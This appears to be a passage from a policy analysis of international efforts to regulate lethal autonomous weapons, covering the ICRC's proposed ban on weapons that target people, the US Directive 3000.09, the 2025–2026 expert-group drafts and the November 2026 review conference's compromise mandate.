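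It would not protect the hospital, because a military radar is military by nature wherever it stands. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, raised a similar problem in an AFP interview that appears in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. He worried that munitions searching for enemy radars may find one on infrastructure that civilians also use. Preventing such an attack would depend on the other limits, such as keeping the search area away from hospitals or having someone who can call the munition back.

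The ICRC's main legal reason for banning weapons that target people is that it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of illegal attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread beyond war. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which the ICRC thinks would probably rule them out. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire or modify them. A treaty would not stop criminals from building their own, but it could keep armies from producing large numbers that criminals might steal or buy.

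Gisel's ethical objection was that such weapons "reduce human beings to data", and that a machine process then decides who lives and who dies. This objection is hard to reconcile with allowing them to attack a crewed tank, since the crew also die because of a machine process and may not appear in its data at all. The legal argument is a better reason to treat tanks differently, because a weapon can recognise them more reliably and is less likely to hit a civilian by mistake.

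### Whether combatants need this protection

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people argue that combatants are lawful targets, so a commander should be free to use such weapons against them if he can follow the existing rules. Their example is an abandoned trench line where everyone may be an enemy soldier. A ban would stop the commander from sending an autonomous drone there, but not from bombarding the trench with artillery.

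Schmitt and Thurnher argued against banning all autonomous weapons in *Out of the loop* (2013). They accepted that existing law might prohibit some of these weapons, but thought others would be unlawful only if used unlawfully. They believed supporters of a ban underestimated how much the law already controlled these weapons. Their argument is less effective against the ICRC, which would leave tank-seeking weapons and missile defences legal.

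The ICRC wants rules "additional and complementary to existing IHL", meaning the law of war. The fact that combatants are lawful targets therefore cannot settle whether states should ban autonomous attacks on people. States have already agreed to protect soldiers from some weapons even though an enemy may lawfully kill them. For example, a protocol to the UN convention on conventional weapons bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. To justify singling out autonomous attacks on people, the ICRC has to show that they have risks that armies cannot adequately control.

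Opponents also doubt that a ban would work. According to a 2016 summary by the Congressional Research Service, they argued that civilian companies were developing much of the same technology, that rival states would not agree, and that terms such as "fully autonomous" were too vague to enforce. Supporters replied that states had negotiated bans on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions despite similar objections.

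A ban is harder to enforce on software than on mines. Inspectors can recognise a stockpile of mines, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software has a profile for people. A ban could still affect what armies order, test and teach their troops to use. Engineers and officers could also cite it as a clear reason to refuse, without having to prove that a particular attack would be illegal.

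In a University of Exeter working paper, Sari (2026) observes that armies have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against objects that are military by nature, where few civilians are present. The ICRC's limit on types of target would thus leave current practice mostly unchanged. Sari expects better sensors and machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places, so the limit would matter more in future. It would also constrain armies more, because they would have to give up attacks that the new technology made possible.

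### The American standard

The United States has no comparable ban on targeting people. Its main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In May 2026, the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* still described that version as the basis of US policy. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and legal reviews.

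The directive does not require a person to approve every target. Most proposed autonomous weapons need an additional review by senior officials before development and again before use. The 2023 version exempts some supervised defensive systems that attack only objects, such as incoming missiles. Systems that select people as targets do not qualify, so American policy keeps part of Canning's distinction by requiring closer review of such systems, though it does not ban them.

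According to the Lieber Institute, the American government wants the appropriate level of human judgment to depend on the system, the mission and the function. A gun that defends a base against a swarm of drones might need less human input during an attack than a munition searching a city. That is sensible, since waiting for an operator to approve each shot could make the gun useless. In March 2026, American diplomats rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argued that existing law already requires human judgment about targets and civilian harm, and that a fixed standard could put their forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored it.

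Outsiders cannot tell when judgment has become too superficial to be "appropriate". The Lieber Institute cites reports that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom Lavender had marked. At that rate, one officer could have reviewed the reported list of 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and approved every target without learning much about any of them. American rules differ from Israel's, but the example shows why many governments want more than an assurance that someone used judgment.

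The Department of Defense can also change the directive without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2016 that no statute governed these weapons and that the directive had in effect become national policy. A treaty would be harder to change, which is one reason that supporters want a treaty and some military powers do not.

### What the government experts agreed

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that limits weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members work by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In 2023 they asked the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) to settle the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years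 under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It would prohibit weapons that users could not operate within the law of war, and any use in which they could not anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The suggested measures included limiting the duration and area of an attack, providing a way to deactivate the weapon, and restricting its use to "military objects".

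By the summer of 2026 the draft no longer included the limit on targets, and it did not ban targeting people. The ICRC said these omissions seriously weakened the text, but it still wanted states to adopt it and start negotiations. It apparently judged that an incomplete text everyone had accepted was a better starting point than another year of argument.

The last week of the talks was mostly about wording. United Nations recordings show In den Bosch explaining that the description depended on what a weapon *can* do, not what its makers mainly designed it to do. On that reading, a Patriot battery would seem to fit the description even in semi-automatic mode, because its crew could switch it to automatic. Canning's robot would fit it at every setting of its dial.

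The experts also argued about where to put the word "specific" in the text, which excluded some weapons sent against "a specific group of targets". Suppose an officer watches ten army trucks leave a depot and sends a drone after them. By the chairman's explanation, the exclusion could apply even if the drone's software selected which truck to hit, because the officer chose the group. The exclusion does not apply if he tells the drone to attack any army truck on the road, because the software then selects from a whole class.

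Brazil, Ireland and other states feared a loophole. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one of the meetings, Ireland's delegate pointed out that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon operates. For example, if a drone takes 40 minutes to reach a convoy, two civilian vans may have joined it by then. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", because a person would then have to choose each truck rather than just the convoy, but In den Bosch kept the original word order and put his explanation on the record.

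He also dropped a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of an earlier session, he explained that some governments objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties they already had. The American delegate said he mainly wanted to state the law accurately for countries with different treaty obligations, which was difficult because the United States and Turkey have not joined Additional Protocol I. But Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted losing the paragraph.

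The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026), though the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final text describes these weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and whether the weapons were predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

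The December draft's phrase "human judgement and control" had also changed, and a Turkish diplomat referred to "control and human judgment". The new order may have helped the United States accept the text, because "human" no longer clearly describes "control". Turkey stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. Governments had still not agreed on how much the text would require them to change their weapons.

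### The vote and the November compromise

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to negotiate further rules. allAfrica (2026) identified the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The resolution could not compel the convention's members to act, and the countries that voted for it did not necessarily support a binding treaty.

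This helps to explain why the reported levels of support vary. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations after the September meeting, 70 of them parties to the convention, or about 55 percent of its members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure halfway through the November conference. The same campaign told Edwards that 130 countries supported a binding agreement in general. All these figures show broad support, but under the convention's rules any one of the 128 members can block a decision.

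Austria wanted the November conference to authorise negotiations on a binding protocol. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), a transcript of a preparatory meeting, its delegate said that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes and warned that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. During the expert talks, Bangladesh had argued on more strategic grounds that states limit weapons when they think it makes them safer, and that waiting could let the technology overtake what they had agreed.

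Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate said existing law was enough, each state should decide how to keep human control, and autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. He wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States also preferred to apply existing law, while Turkey had said the group's work should not lead to a binding agreement. Britain and China supported further work within the convention and stressed the need for consensus, but neither called for a binding treaty at that meeting.

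These governments had different reasons for wanting to keep control of the process. Military powers that are developing autonomous weapons would lose the most options under a ban. States that expect to buy few such weapons, or expect to face them, have more to gain from a ban. The American legal objections, though sincere, also protect American freedom to develop new weapons.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Russian objections to the procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and the final negotiations continued until after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Members then gave the expert group two more years to develop an agreement on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. The group is due to recommend the agreement's legal form in 2028.

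Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, said that members settled on the verb "develop" as a compromise because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reported. Thöni elsewhere called the work the "elaboration" of an international instrument. He expected it to clarify which weapons the law of war prohibited and which it allowed under regulation. The choice of verb matters because a group told to negotiate a treaty would have had a clear legal goal, whereas this one may finish with guidelines that no state has to follow.

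Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and told reporters a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for bans on unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Nakamitsu was right that the talks had moved beyond discussing elements, but the new mandate did not settle the disagreement that had prevented a treaty.

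Supporters could take the issue to the General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. Anews mentions it as a possible alternative forum. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ICRC's ban on targeting people without giving any one government a veto. But it would bind only the states that joined, which would probably not include Russia.
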